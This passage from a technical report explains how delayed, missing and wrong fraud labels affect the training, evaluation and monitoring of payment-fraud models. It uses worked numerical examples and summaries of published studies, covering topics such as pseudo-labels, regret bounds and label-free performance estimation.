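Such a payment will either never get a report, with probability 1 − *p*, or get one later. The full likelihood is the product of these terms over all payments, and fitting the model means finding the values of *p* and *λ* that maximize it. Since *F*(*a*) is 1 − *e*^(−*λa*) for an exponential delay, the second term equals 1 − *pF*(*a*). *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) uses that form, which shows the link to the maturation curve.

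With a fitted model, a team can calculate the chance that a payment without a report will still get one, which is *pe*^(−*λa*) divided by the second term. Take a payment with a 2% chance of fraud when it was made, and an average reporting delay of 30 days. After 30 days without a report, the chance has fallen to 0.75%, and after 90 days to 0.10%. An old payment without a report therefore counts almost fully as genuine, but the lack of a report on yesterday's payment is very little evidence. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that the operator keeps only the model of *p* for predictions once training is over, and objects that a separate delay model makes a production system considerably more expensive and complex.

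Safari and colleagues tested the model on two months of clicks from the advertising company Criteo, for which they knew the eventual outcomes. The fitting often failed to converge, especially in the first two weeks, and the predictions were poor even after they excluded the failed fits. With about 100 features, fitting took 2,546 seconds on average, compared with 121 seconds for their own method, which also predicted better. Their method first fits a naive model that treats every click without a conversion as final, then adjusts the result for the delay. If all clicks had the same age and no features, this adjustment would amount to dividing the naive conversion rate by *F*(*a*).

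Recent data also make it hard to estimate the fraud rate *p* separately from the reporting rate *λ*. When a transaction's age *a* is short compared with the average reporting delay, the probability *F*(*a*) that a fraud has been reported is roughly *λa*, so the chance of having seen a report is roughly *pλa*. Doubling *p* and halving *λ* would therefore produce almost the same data.

Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, also used Criteo's clicks. They measured log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. Across all advertising campaigns, Chapelle's model scored 0.345 and the naive one 0.357. On recent campaigns, Chapelle's model did much worse than the naive one, with 0.369 against 0.282. Yoshikawa and Imai's own version, which learns the shape of the delay from the data, scored best in both tests,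 with 0.344 and 0.258. However, their test data had the same defect that the models were meant to correct. The test clicks came from about a day, and any conversion after that period counted as no conversion, so a model could score worse for correctly predicting a purchase a week later.

The exponential shape is itself a weak point. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) report in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails and often fit no standard distribution. Payment fraud may be similar. An exponential curve through Ant International's 67.2% at day 30 would reach 89% by day 60, but the actual figure was 85.3%. Letting the rate vary between payments, as Chapelle does, could explain some of this difference, because a mixture of fast and slow reports has a longer tail than a single exponential.

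Some of the model's other assumptions, listed by Safari and colleagues, fit fraud badly. One is that a conversion never turns back into a non-conversion, whereas a shop can win a dispute and have a chargeback reversed. Another is that the probability of conversion stays fixed over time. Concept drift violates that assumption, so if a team fits one model to six months of payments, a gang that first appeared last week will hardly affect the estimate of *p*. The model also estimates the chance of a fraud *report*, so it can't correct for frauds that nobody reports.

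### When the correction goes wrong

Frauds reported early often differ in kind from those reported late. Suppose that, of the 2,000 missed frauds in the example, 1,200 are large purchases and 800 are small subscription charges, and that victims report 60% of the purchases and 10% of the subscription charges within 30 days. That makes 720 + 80 = 800 reports, or 40% overall, as before. The early reports underrepresent subscription fraud, which makes up 10% of them but 40% of all the missed frauds.

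Now suppose missed fraud doubles to 4,000, and all the extra frauds are subscription charges. The team receives 720 + 280 = 1,000 reports by day 30, divides by 0.40 and estimates 2,500, so it sees a rise of a quarter instead of a doubling. If the extra frauds were all large purchases, the same calculation would overestimate the total at 5,000. Separate curves for the two kinds correct the error in this example, because 280 divided by 0.10 gives the correct 2,800 subscription frauds. But each curve then rests on fewer reports, and the team has to identify the right groups beforehand.

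Reporting speed can also change. If a bank falls behind with its disputes and *F*(30) drops from 40% to 30%, the 4,000 frauds of the bad month produce only 1,200 reports by day 30. Dividing by the old 0.40 gives an estimate of 3,000 frauds, which is a quarter too low. The team can't detect the error from the count alone, because 3,000 frauds at the old speed would also produce 1,200 reports. It learns April's true *F*(30) only at the end of August, when April's payments are mature.

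The dates of fraud reports can give early signs of whether fraud has fallen or reporting has slowed. A backlog at a bank delays the labels for payments of every age at once, while a real fall in fraud affects only payments made after it began. Epidemiologists have also had to deal with changing delays. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* found that ignoring changes in the reporting delay can severely bias the estimates, and its preferred model lets the delay change over time and differ by weekday.

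The uncertainty is largest for the newest payments. The table assumes 4,000 missed frauds, each with the same independent chance of being reported by the given age. The last column gives the average estimate if the true value of *F* is one percentage point lower than the team believes.

| Age of payments | Assumed *F* | Expected reports | 95% range of the estimate | Estimate if *F* is one point lower |
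|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2% | 80 | 3,130 to 4,870 | 2,000 |
| 10 days | 10% | 400 | 3,630 to 4,370 | 3,600 |
| 30 days | 40% | 1,600 | 3,850 to 4,150 | 3,900 |
| 90 days | 90% | 3,600 | 3,960 to 4,040 | 3,956 |

By day 30, the estimate is good enough to show a doubling if the curve is right. At day 3, a one-point error in the curve halves the estimate and completely hides the doubling. The true ranges are probably wider, because one gang's victims may all report in the same week. The Bavarian counts also varied more than independent reports would have.

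For a small shop, the newest period may contain no confirmed fraud. Recall is then zero divided by zero, and Prati and de Faria warn that software often fills in a 0 or a 1 without notice, which puts an artificial step in the chart. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a shop needs about 3,000 payments for a 95% chance of at least one fraud, plus those that arrive while it waits for the labels. If labels take 90 days and the chart covers the last 30, every payment drops off the chart before its label arrives.

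Prati and de Faria also tried to fill the gap with the model's own scores. Their method counts each unlabelled payment at its estimated probability of fraud and replaces that figure when the label arrives. They tested it on a public dataset of 284,807 card payments, with simulated delays and with labels for only a random 10% of the payments that the model flagged. The estimated recall was off by 1 percentage point without delay, but 14 points too low with delay. Weighting the audited payments by their probability of selection, as Stripe did, kept the average error within half a point in both cases. The weighting benefited from exact selection probabilities, which the researchers knew because they had simulated the audit.

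### Testing a model on what was known at the time

Late labels can also make a test on past data too favourable if it uses labels that nobody had at the time. Suppose a team wants to know how well a model retrained on 1 October last year would have handled that October's payments. It takes September's payments from the database, trains a model on them and tests it on October's. The database now contains all 2,000 of September's missed frauds, but on 1 October the team had reports of perhaps 350. If a gang made 500 purchases from 15 September onwards, the model in the test learns from all 500, while a model trained on 1 October would have had about 40. The test therefore makes it look as if the team could have responded to a new fraud weeks before it could have known about it.

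To run a fair test, the team must have stored the time of each decision, the model's score at that time, and the date each label arrived or changed. Prati and de Faria express the rule for using a label as a mask, which is 1 if the evaluator may use the label and 0 otherwise. For a payment made at time *k* whose label takes *Δ* to arrive, the mask at time *t* is 1 only if *k* + *Δ* ≤ *t* and someone supplies the label. If a payment is refused and not randomly released, the mask stays at 0. The team cannot apply this rule if its database overwrites "genuine" with "fraud" without recording the date.

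Research on data streams has often ignored the delay. In the usual procedure, known as test-then-train or prequential evaluation, the model predicts a case and then learns its true label before the next case arrives. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) instead puts each case in a queue with the prediction that the model made on arrival. The evaluator scores that prediction, and the model trains on the case, only when the label arrives. Scoring the original prediction is essential for fraud, because by June a model may flag a purchase that it let through in March. Prati and de Faria cite a comparison on eleven datasets with seven levels of delay, in which measured performance fell as the delay grew. A test with immediate labels will therefore tend to overstate how well the system performs in use.

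Some systems can revise a prediction before the true label arrives. In *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet (2020) propose measures for these intermediate predictions, in addition to the usual ones for the first and last predictions. They note that the importance of the first prediction depends on the problem. An airline can usefully update its forecast of a late arrival while the plane is in the air. A payment company has to approve or refuse a payment immediately, so the first prediction matters most, though a better one the next day can still lead the company to block the card.

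*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) points out that an evaluator can calculate a model's error only for cases whose labels have arrived. The team should therefore hold back late labels when it trains the model and sets its threshold, but not when it calculates the final score. In the example, it would train on the labels that had arrived by 1 October and calculate the final score for October's payments with the labels it had at the end of February.

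## What does retraining on old outcomes cost?

A team retraining its fraud model on 1 October must choose which payments to train on. June's payments are more than 90 days old, so cardholders and banks have reported over 90% of the frauds the system missed, but a model trained on them would learn the fraud patterns of early summer. September's payments are current, but only about 350 of the 2,000 frauds the system missed that month have been reported, and the database lists the other 1,650 as genuine payments.

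June's data contain none of the gang's 500 purchases, which began on 15 September. In September's data, about 40 of them are labelled as fraud and the other 460 count as genuine. A model that learned these labels exactly would estimate an 8% chance of fraud for a kind of purchase that is always fraudulent. That estimate is far too low, but it is still about 40 times the fraud rate of roughly 0.2% in the European card data discussed below. Incomplete labels can therefore still help a model that only has to rank payments by risk. They do more harm if the system refuses payments whose estimated chance of fraud is above a fixed level.

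### Separate models for quick and slow labels

Investigator feedback partly solves this problem because it arrives within days, but it covers only the few payments that the current model flagged as suspicious. In 2015, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied how a model should combine this feedback with the slower labels in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. They used data from the payment company Worldline to simulate its daily routine. Each day, investigators check the 100 riskiest payments by calling the cardholders. Each payment gets a label after seven days, whether or not investigators checked it, and any payment that nobody has reported counts as genuine.

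The obvious approach is to pool all the labels and train one model on them. The researchers instead trained one model on the last week of feedback, which is 700 payments, and another on 16 days of delayed labels, which is about 2.5 million payments. They then combined the two scores:

*P*(fraud) = *α* × *P*_feedback + (1 − *α*) × *P*_delayed

The weight *α* was one half, so the final score is a plain average.

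One reason for keeping the models apart is that the delayed labels overwhelm the feedback when a team pools them. The way these models handle rare fraud probably makes this worse. Each model is a random forest, which averages the estimates of 100 decision trees. Each tree in the pooled forest trains on all of the roughly 5,300 known frauds and on an equally large random sample of the genuine payments. A week of feedback contains about 300 false alarms, the genuine payments most easily mistaken for fraud. On average, fewer than one of these ends up in any given tree's sample, whereas the feedback model trains on all of them.

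The two sets of labels also train models for different tasks. A model trained on feedback learns to tell real frauds from false alarms among payments that already look suspicious, and its training data contains very few ordinary purchases. The delayed labels cover ordinary purchases too, but they are at least a week old. Averaging the two models' scores favours payments that score high on both. A payment that scores 0.95 on one model and 0.20 on the other averages 0.575, well below a payment that scores 0.85 on both. With only 100 alerts a day for about 160,000 payments, a payment usually needs a high score from both models to reach an investigator.

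The researchers measured alert precision, the share of each day's 100 alerts that were fraud.

| Labels used for training | Precision, 2013 data | Precision, 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 0.540 | 0.549 |
| Feedback and delayed labels pooled | 0.563 | 0.559 |
| Feedback only | 0.609 | 0.596 |
| Separate models, scores averaged | 0.697 | 0.657 |

Separate models found about 13 more frauds per 100 alerts than the pooled model in the 2013 data, and 10 more in the 2014 data. Even the feedback model alone, trained on 700 payments, outperformed the pooled model, which was trained on millions. The gain was similar when the researchers trained a separate forest on each day of delayed labels, and precision rose from 0.555 to 0.683 in the 2013 data and from 0.516 to 0.634 in the 2014 data.

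*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), a longer study, repeated the comparison on more than 75 million payments from two periods within three years. Separate models again gave more precise alerts than pooling. But the feedback model was by far the worst at ranking all payments, which fits the idea that it had learned only about suspicious ones. The study also included an ideal model trained on the most recent week of payments. No company could build this model, because it needs every label to be correct and available immediately. It beat the model trained on delayed labels on every measure. Both had about a week of complete labels, so the difference comes mainly from the age of the payments.

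The researchers tried several ways of giving more weight each day to whichever model had done better the day before, but none beat equal weights. They then tested nine weights for each day and picked the best one in hindsight. The best weight averaged 0.52, and using it barely improved the results.

They also tried to correct for the way the system had selected the feedback, by giving more weight to payments that had been unlikely to trigger an alert. Stripe weights randomly released payments on the same principle, but here the correction made the alerts less precise. The riskiest payments were the most likely to be selected, so the correction reduced the influence of the cases that investigators most need the model to recognise. The correction worked when the researchers instead drew the training payments at random from those above 500 euros.

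### What happened when fraud changed

To test how change affects the models' performance, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined a month of payments from 2013 to a month from 2014, so that nearly a year of change appeared from one day to the next. The table gives the average alert precision in the month before and the month after the join.

| Months joined | Pooled labels | Separate models, averaged |
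|---|---|---|
| September 2013 and August 2014 | 0.332, then 0.570 | 0.598, then 0.714 |
| October 2013 and September 2014 | 0.758, then 0.391 | 0.788, then 0.594 |
| November 2013 and August 2014 | 0.640, then 0.546 | 0.768, then 0.675 |

The averaged models did better in all six months. In the October test, the pooled model lost almost half its precision, while the averaged models lost a quarter of theirs. The September test is harder to interpret because precision rose after the change. Precision depends on the amount of fraud as well as on how well a model has adapted, and the 2017 study confirmed that it rises and falls with the daily number of fraudulent cards.

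In that later study, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues built ten such joined streams and measured the share of checked cards that were fraudulent. That share fell by 7.7% with the averaged models and by 12.5% with the model trained only on delayed labels. Because the delayed-label model used no feedback, the comparison shows the value of having recent feedback but not how much of the benefit comes from keeping it separate.

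These experiments are a decade old and assumed short delays. The main tests assumed that every label was complete and correct after seven days, and the longest delay tested was 15 days. For the 15-day delay, the researchers also doubled the feedback history from 15 to 30 days, and the extra feedback made up for the older labels. At Ant International, about a third of the fraud labels were still missing after 30 days. If a company had delays like that, its delayed labels would be much older, so recent feedback should be more useful, though the company may have no investigators to provide it.

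The following year, *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) kept the weighted average of the two models and examined which payments investigators should check. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had ruled out checks made only to gather information, because each one leaves a riskier payment unexamined and investigators would ignore the request. Carcillo's group, which shared two members with the earlier one, tested such checks on 12 million payments. Their procedure reserves some of the day's 100 checks for payments whose labels would be useful for training the model. They also tried adding unchecked payments to the training data as genuine. With fraud at 0.2%, that label would be wrong for only about 2 in 1,000 payments picked at random.

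### Provisional labels at Meta

Another way to get recent labels is to infer them from what happens soon after the payment. Sarig, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, did this for systems at Meta that predict nonpayment, which is broader than fraud and covers both users who fail to pay for a service and payments that are later reversed. The final outcome usually takes weeks or months to appear, and the behaviour that precedes nonpayment changes quickly in the meantime.

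The team that trains the next model can use events from the days after each payment. For example, if a user's card is refused for the next charge, nonpayment of the previous one is more likely, though not certain. Sarig and colleagues turn such signals into pseudo-labels, which stand in for the real labels during training. The new model still predicts from the information available at the time of payment, but it can learn from much more recent payments.

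Retraining on complete labels from an earlier period can bias the model, because the labels are accurate but the behaviour they describe may have changed. Pseudo-labels avoid this bias by describing current behaviour, but some of them are wrong, which adds variance (the result depends more on chance). For an estimate of a nonpayment rate, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

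An invented example shows when each source is better. Suppose a company wants to know today's nonpayment rate for one kind of purchase. It has 1,000 payments from today and 1,000 from ninety days ago, when the rate was 2%. An early signal now marks 60% of the payments that will go unpaid, and wrongly marks 2% of the others. If the true rate is *q*, the expected share of marked payments is 0.60*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*). The company can therefore estimate *q* by subtracting 0.02 from the marked share and dividing by 0.58. That division multiplies the random error by 1/0.58, or about 1.7. The table gives the typical error of each estimate (the square root of the expected squared error).

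| True rate today | Error with complete labels from 90 days ago | Error with pseudo-labels from today |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| 3% | 1.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 3.0 points | 1.2 points |

Old labels are better if the fraud rate hasn't changed, but pseudo-labels are better once it has moved by about one percentage point. At a true rate of 5%, using 10,000 payments instead of 1,000 reduces the error from pseudo-labels to about 0.4 points. The error from old labels stays at 3 points, because adding more old payments gives no information about a change that came after them. Pseudo-labels should therefore suit large companies best.

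The signal's accuracy can also drift. If nonpayers learn to avoid the behaviour it detects, and it now catches only 40% of them, the same calculation gives an estimate of 3.3% when the true rate is 5%. The company can't measure the signal's current accuracy until the real labels arrive, so it still needs the delayed labels to calibrate the fast ones.

Sarig and colleagues report a favourable balance between the two errors in offline and live experiments on several of Meta's systems. On live traffic, the method produced a statistically significant increase in revenue after subtracting losses from nonpayment. Revenue net of these losses is a sensible measure because a model can cut nonpayment simply by refusing more customers. They don't give the size of the increase in their abstract, and with as many users as Meta has, even a small increase can be statistically significant.

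### When faster labels made things worse

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) found that shorter delays don't always help. The paper tested a cautious procedure for replacing a model on 13 data streams, including electricity prices, weather, flight delays and readings from insect sensors. None of the streams contained payments, and some had artificial changes added.

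The procedure retrains a model only if a statistical test signals a change, labels have arrived for at least 70% of the cases in the training window, and the current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the test signals a change but the other conditions aren't met, the procedure alerts a person and keeps the current model. A new model first handles a fifth of the cases in one trial, then all of them in a second, and the procedure returns to the old model if the new one does worse.

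The researchers scored each procedure by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions, with one retraining penalized as much as one wrong prediction. Labels normally arrived 800 cases late. Removing the delay raised the score by an average of 1,796 (roughly 2%) on four streams but lowered it by an average of 21,179 (roughly 11%) on two insect-sensor streams. On the first four streams, a delay of 200 cases gave a slightly higher average score than no delay.

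A likely reason is that faster labels changed when the system retrained. The training window begins at the estimated start of the change, and without the delay a new model could be ready 800 cases sooner. If the change is still under way, or an earlier pattern is about to return, a model trained sooner may learn a pattern that soon stops holding. Each retraining also changes the errors the detector receives, which affects when later retrainings happen. The experiment can't separate these effects. The ten runs on each stream also used the same sequence of cases and differed only in which cases went to the model on trial.

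Other settings in the study are also relevant to the choice between recent labels and plentiful ones. When the procedure could retrain with 50% of the labels instead of 70%, the score fell by 6,512 on one insect stream and rose by 6,708 on the other. Lengthening the training window from 2,700 cases to 4,000 raised the score by 3,120 on the first four streams and lowered it by 43,507 on the insect streams. These large, opposing effects suggest that no single waiting time suits every kind of data, so a payment company would have to test different waiting times on its own past data.

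A cautious team has to wait out the label delay three times, according to the study's formula for the length of a replacement: once before it can train the new model, and once for each of two trials. With the study's settings, replacing a model took at least 6,390 cases, of which 2,400 were spent waiting for labels. A payment company that followed the same steps with a 60-day delay would spend 180 days just waiting for labels.

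Such caution was usually not worthwhile when the penalty for retraining was small. When each retraining counted as one wrong prediction, procedures that retrained on a fixed schedule or at every signal of change had the best or joint best score on every stream. Removing the trials from the cautious procedure raised its score on 11 of the 13 streams. It beat both retraining procedures, and doing nothing, on only four streams, and only when the penalty for each retraining reached a threshold of 41 to 237 wrong predictions, depending on the stream. The score counts all errors equally, but a bad fraud model can let through one very large theft, so a bank may reasonably want the trials anyway.

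### The worst-case cost of delay

Experiments show how much a delay worsened decisions on particular data, and the theory of online learning is used to work out how much it could worsen them in the worst case. A learner makes a series of decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1, for example 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight from a given set. If the learner makes 900 errors in a year and the best policy in the set would have made 700, the regret is 200.

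When outcomes arrive late, a well-designed learner can keep its expected regret within an amount proportional to

√((*KT* + *D*) log *N*)

*K* is the number of possible actions, such as approving or refusing a payment. *T* is the number of decisions, and *N* is the number of policies compared. *D* is the total delay, which is the number of further decisions the learner makes while waiting for each outcome, summed over all decisions. If each outcome arrives *d* decisions late, *D* is about *dT*.

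A simpler case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the learner eventually finds out how every policy would have done on every decision. Without delay, standard algorithms keep regret to about √(*T* log *N*). With a delay of *d* decisions, the learner can run *d* + 1 copies of such an algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last decision before its next turn. Each copy makes *T*/(*d* + 1) decisions, and the combined regret is

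(*d* + 1) × √(*T* log *N*/(*d* + 1)) = √((*d* + 1)*T* log *N*)

Since (*d* + 1)*T* equals *T* + *D*, this is the formula above without the *K*. The *K* appears when the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took, which slows learning. A fraud system is partly in that position, because it learns nothing from the payments it refuses.

Now suppose a company makes *n* decisions a day for 365 days and every label takes 60 days. Then *T* is 365*n* and the delay is 60*n* decisions, so *D* is about 365*n* × 60*n*. The delay's part of the regret, before constants and logarithms, is √*D*, or about 148*n*. Dividing by the 365*n* decisions gives the average per decision:

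√(60/365) ≈ 0.41

The daily volume *n* cancels out, so a company that makes ten times as many decisions has ten times the total regret from delay but the same average per decision. The other part of the bound shrinks with volume. For two actions, √(*KT*)/*T* is about 0.0007 at 10,000 decisions a day and about 0.0002 at 100,000. Delay therefore accounts for nearly all of the bound for any large payment company. Halving the delay part would require cutting the delay to a quarter, from 60 days to 15.

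An extreme case shows why volume doesn't help. Suppose an opponent tosses a coin every 60 days to decide which of two policies will be right on every payment until the next toss, while the other is wrong on every payment. The company learns the result of each toss only when the next one is due, whether it handles a thousand payments in between or a million. A year contains about six such periods, and the company is right in three of them on average. The better of the two policies in hindsight is right in 3.94 of the six on average, because one side of the coin usually comes up more often. The average regret is therefore 0.94/6, or about 0.16 per decision. The formula's 0.41 is larger because it leaves out the constants.

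Both numbers are for the worst case, in which circumstances change in the way that hurts the learner most, so they are not forecasts. Real fraud usually changes less completely, some labels arrive within days, and most payments are ordinary purchases that any reasonable policy would approve. Regret is also an incomplete measure for a fraud team, because it compares the learner with a *fixed* policy. If fraud changes several times in a year, even the best fixed policy may do badly, so a learner could have no regret and still miss much of the fraud.

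### Adding missing and wrong labels

The formula assumes that every label for an action the learner took eventually arrives and is correct. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, a preprint from Mastercard, quotes a version for payments that drops this assumption. It comes from a companion paper and is a lower bound, so it gives an amount of regret that no method can avoid in the worst case:

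*R* ≥ *c* × √( (*KT* + *D*) log *N* / ((1 − *γ*)(1 − *δ*)(1 − *ε*₁₀ − *ε*₀₁)²) )

*R* is the regret and *c* is a constant. *γ* and *δ* represent the labels lost to refused payments and to frauds that banks never report. *ε*₁₀ is the probability that a fraud is labeled genuine, and *ε*₀₁ is the probability that a genuine payment is labeled fraud. Each of these shrinks the denominator, which raises the bound.

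Dhama illustrates the losses with 10,000 frauds among a million payments. The system refuses 4,000 of them, and banks never report another 2,000. The labels for 1,500 more have not arrived when training begins, and about 200 of the remaining 2,500 labels are wrong. The model therefore trains on about 2,300 correctly labelled frauds. These are also unrepresentative, because they come disproportionately from banks that report quickly and thoroughly.

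In this example, *γ* is 0.4 and *δ* is one third. Dhama suggests that, among payments with labels, 3% to 8% of frauds and 5% to 15% of genuine payments are typically mislabelled, so the calculation here uses 5% and 10%. The denominator is then 0.6 × 0.667 × 0.85², or 0.29, and the bound is 1.9 times what it would be with complete and correct labels. If delay accounts for nearly all of the bound, then by the same formula the delay would have to be about 3.5 times as long to raise the bound by as much.

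Delays that differ between banks cause further problems. Suppose 60% of fraud labels arrive in time for training, but the share is 90% at some banks and 30% at others, with equal numbers of payments from each group. A team can correct for the missing labels with inverse-probability weights, which would all be 1.67 if the share were 60% everywhere. With the uneven shares, the average weight is the mean of 1/0.9 and 1/0.3, or 2.22, which is a third higher, and the variance of the corrected estimate rises accordingly. Dhama points out that criminals can exploit the uneven delays by concentrating on cards from slow banks, without knowing anything about the fraud model.

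The preprint proposes a method for estimating fraud rates from such labels. In its simplest form, the method starts with a model's prediction *f* for each payment. If a label *y* has arrived, it adds the prediction error *y* − *f*, divided by the probability that the label would be available. That probability is the product of the chances of approval, reporting and timely arrival. For example, if those chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.27 and each error counts about 3.7 times. The average over all payments is the estimated fraud rate, which is right if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. Dhama also corrects wrong labels with the subtraction and division used for the pseudo-labels above.

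The guarantee needs the same two assumptions as for refused payments, overlap and outcomes missing at random, and both are hard to meet with payment data. A fixed refusal threshold violates overlap. The second assumption must now also hold for reporting and delay, but cardholders report frauds, not genuine purchases. A team that labels a payment genuine after a long period without a report needs to know how often that label is wrong. Dhama suggests estimating the error rates from independently investigated payments or from the outcomes of disputes. Dispute outcomes can reveal false fraud claims, but not frauds that nobody disputed. The preprint's eight listed contributions consist of a model, proofs and a design for a working system, with no test on real payments.

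## Can a monitor detect a failing model before the labels arrive?

While a company waits for labels, software can check the features and scores of new payments within hours for signs of trouble. These checks can detect many changes in the kinds of payments that arrive, but they can miss concept drift, which may not change the features or scores.

### Comparing recent payments with older ones

Banks commonly measure how far a feature or a score has shifted with the Population Stability Index (PSI). The team sorts payments into bins, such as ranges of amounts, and compares each bin's share of recent payments, *aᵢ*, with its share in a reference period, *eᵢ*:

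PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

The index is 0 if no share has changed. Take the shop that starts selling abroad, where foreign cards go from 5% to 30% of payments. With one bin for foreign cards and one for domestic cards, the PSI is

(0.30 − 0.05) × ln(0.30/0.05) + (0.70 − 0.95) × ln(0.70/0.95) = 0.448 + 0.076 = 0.52

Solozobov reports that financial companies typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, but that this threshold has no theoretical grounding or known error rate. The shop's PSI of 0.52 is far above the threshold, yet the model may still be working well. If it handles foreign cards as accurately as domestic ones, the team only loses an afternoon investigating the alarm.

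The index can also stay near zero during a serious attack. Suppose a company handles a million payments a month, of which 1,000 are night-time gift-card purchases, and the gang from the earlier example adds 500 more. The share of such purchases rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, and the PSI is about 0.0002, a thousandth of the usual threshold. The gang's purchases would still make up a quarter of the 2,000 frauds the system misses in a month.

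A more sensitive test doesn't solve this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and is used to judge whether chance could explain it. With three million payments in each period, any gap above about 0.13 percentage points is significant at the 1% level. Ordinary changes, such as the start of the school holidays, could easily cause a gap that size, so the team would get alarms nearly every month.

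### Asking another model

A team can also run a second model on the same payments and count how often the two disagree. Suppose the company's model flags 5,000 payments, the second model flags 6,000, and 4,000 payments are on both lists. The models disagree about 3,000 payments. Exactly one model is wrong about each of these, so together they have made at least 3,000 errors. If disagreements double the next month, this minimum doubles too.

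The team can't tell from the number of disagreements which model is wrong. Nor does that number set an upper limit on errors, because the models can make the same mistake. If both learned from months when night-time gift-card purchases were harmless, both will approve the gang's purchases. Solozobov lists this limitation, along with the cost of maintaining several models. He expects fewer false alarms than from tests on features, since the models should still agree after a harmless shift, but he did not test the method in his study.

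### Estimating precision from the model's own scores

Confidence-based performance estimation produces an actual figure for precision or recall. It requires calibrated scores, which means that among payments with a score of 0.7, about 70% really are fraud. The formulas appear in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which applied the method to objects in the sky. With a calibrated fraud probability *pᵢ* for each payment and a threshold *t* for flagging it, the estimates are:

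- caught frauds: the sum of *pᵢ* over payments with *pᵢ* ≥ *t*
- false alarms: the sum of 1 − *pᵢ* over the same payments
- missed frauds: the sum of *pᵢ* over payments with *pᵢ* < *t*

Suppose a model flags 100 payments whose fraud probabilities average 0.7. The method estimates 70 frauds and 30 false alarms, for a precision of 0.7. If the other 99,900 payments have an average fraud probability of 0.0003, the method estimates about 30 missed frauds. Estimated recall is then about 70 of 100 expected frauds, also 0.7. The team can calculate both figures on the day of the payments.

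A monitor can also give a range for its performance estimates. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification* (2025) treats each confusion-matrix count as a random variable and derives a probability distribution for the performance measure calculated from those counts. If 100 flagged payments are independent and each has a 0.7 chance of being fraud, precision should fall between about 0.61 and 0.79 in 95% of cases.

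Now suppose a gang that used to buy train tickets abroad stops, and an equal number of genuine travellers start making the same purchases. The model still flags 100 payments of the same kinds, with the same scores, but only 40 are now fraud. True precision has fallen to 0.4, but the estimate is still 0.7. The range is still 0.61 to 0.79, because it allows for chance but assumes that the probabilities are right. Solozobov warns that after concept drift these estimates typically make a model look better than it is, when the team most needs an accurate figure.

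Fraud models are often badly calibrated from the start. Because fraud is rare, teams may train on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did. If 0.2% of all payments are fraudulent, a model trained this way gives a payment of average risk a score of about 50%. The team has to convert such scores into probabilities before using the method. The conversion requires labelled payments, and the latest complete labels are months old.

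Covariate drift can upset calibration even when the relation between features and fraud is stable. Suppose two thirds of the payments scored 0.7 come from domestic cards and one third from foreign cards, and that 80% of the domestic payments and 50% of the foreign ones are fraudulent. The overall fraud rate is 70%, so the score is calibrated. If the proportions reverse, the overall rate falls to 60%, even though the rate within each group has not changed.

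Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this by adapting the calibration to the new mix of cases. In the example, an adapted method would estimate 0.6, but it has to assume that the 80% and the 50% still hold.

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) compares a plain average of the model's confidence with more complex estimators of its performance. The average did better in many cases on synthetic data under covariate drift. However, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the case, so a good result on one company's payments is weak evidence about another's.

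In the tutorial *How to Monitor a Credit Card Fraud Detection ML Model*, the monitoring software company NannyML applied the method of Białek and colleagues to a public dataset of card payments. Estimated recall was steady at first and then fell. Several features had shifted at the same time, and NannyML concluded that covariate drift was the likely cause. It could not rule out concept drift, which it said it could not detect without outcome data. The dataset contains the true labels, but the tutorial doesn't compare the estimates with them.

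### Why features alone cannot reveal concept drift

Better software would not remove this limit. Any monitor without labels is a rule that turns the features of recent payments, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, into an alarm or no alarm. The rule may use the model's scores, a rival model's scores or the estimates above, but these all come from the same features. How often the rule raises an alarm therefore depends only on P(*x*), the distribution of the features.

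Two months can have the same P(*x*) even if 1% of night-time gift-card purchases are fraud in one and 60% are in the other. Before the labels arrive, the monitor receives the same kind of data in both months, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. If it raises false alarms in 5% of quiet months, it will also raise an alarm in 5% of the bad ones. It can detect more of them only by giving more false alarms.

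Solozobov discusses methods that appear to avoid the limit, such as counting the payments close to a model's decision threshold. A new fraud may well change that count, but the method helps only if the fraudulent payments look different, which a careful criminal tries to avoid.

A team can sometimes infer more from the features if it makes assumptions about what changed. Suppose 60% of frauds and 10% of genuine payments come from a new device. When 0.2% of payments are fraud, new devices account for 10.1% of all payments. If that share rises to 10.2%, the team can infer that fraud has doubled to 0.4%, provided fraudulent and genuine payments are each as likely to come from a new device as before. But the share would also rise to 10.2% without any more fraud if slightly more genuine customers bought new phones.

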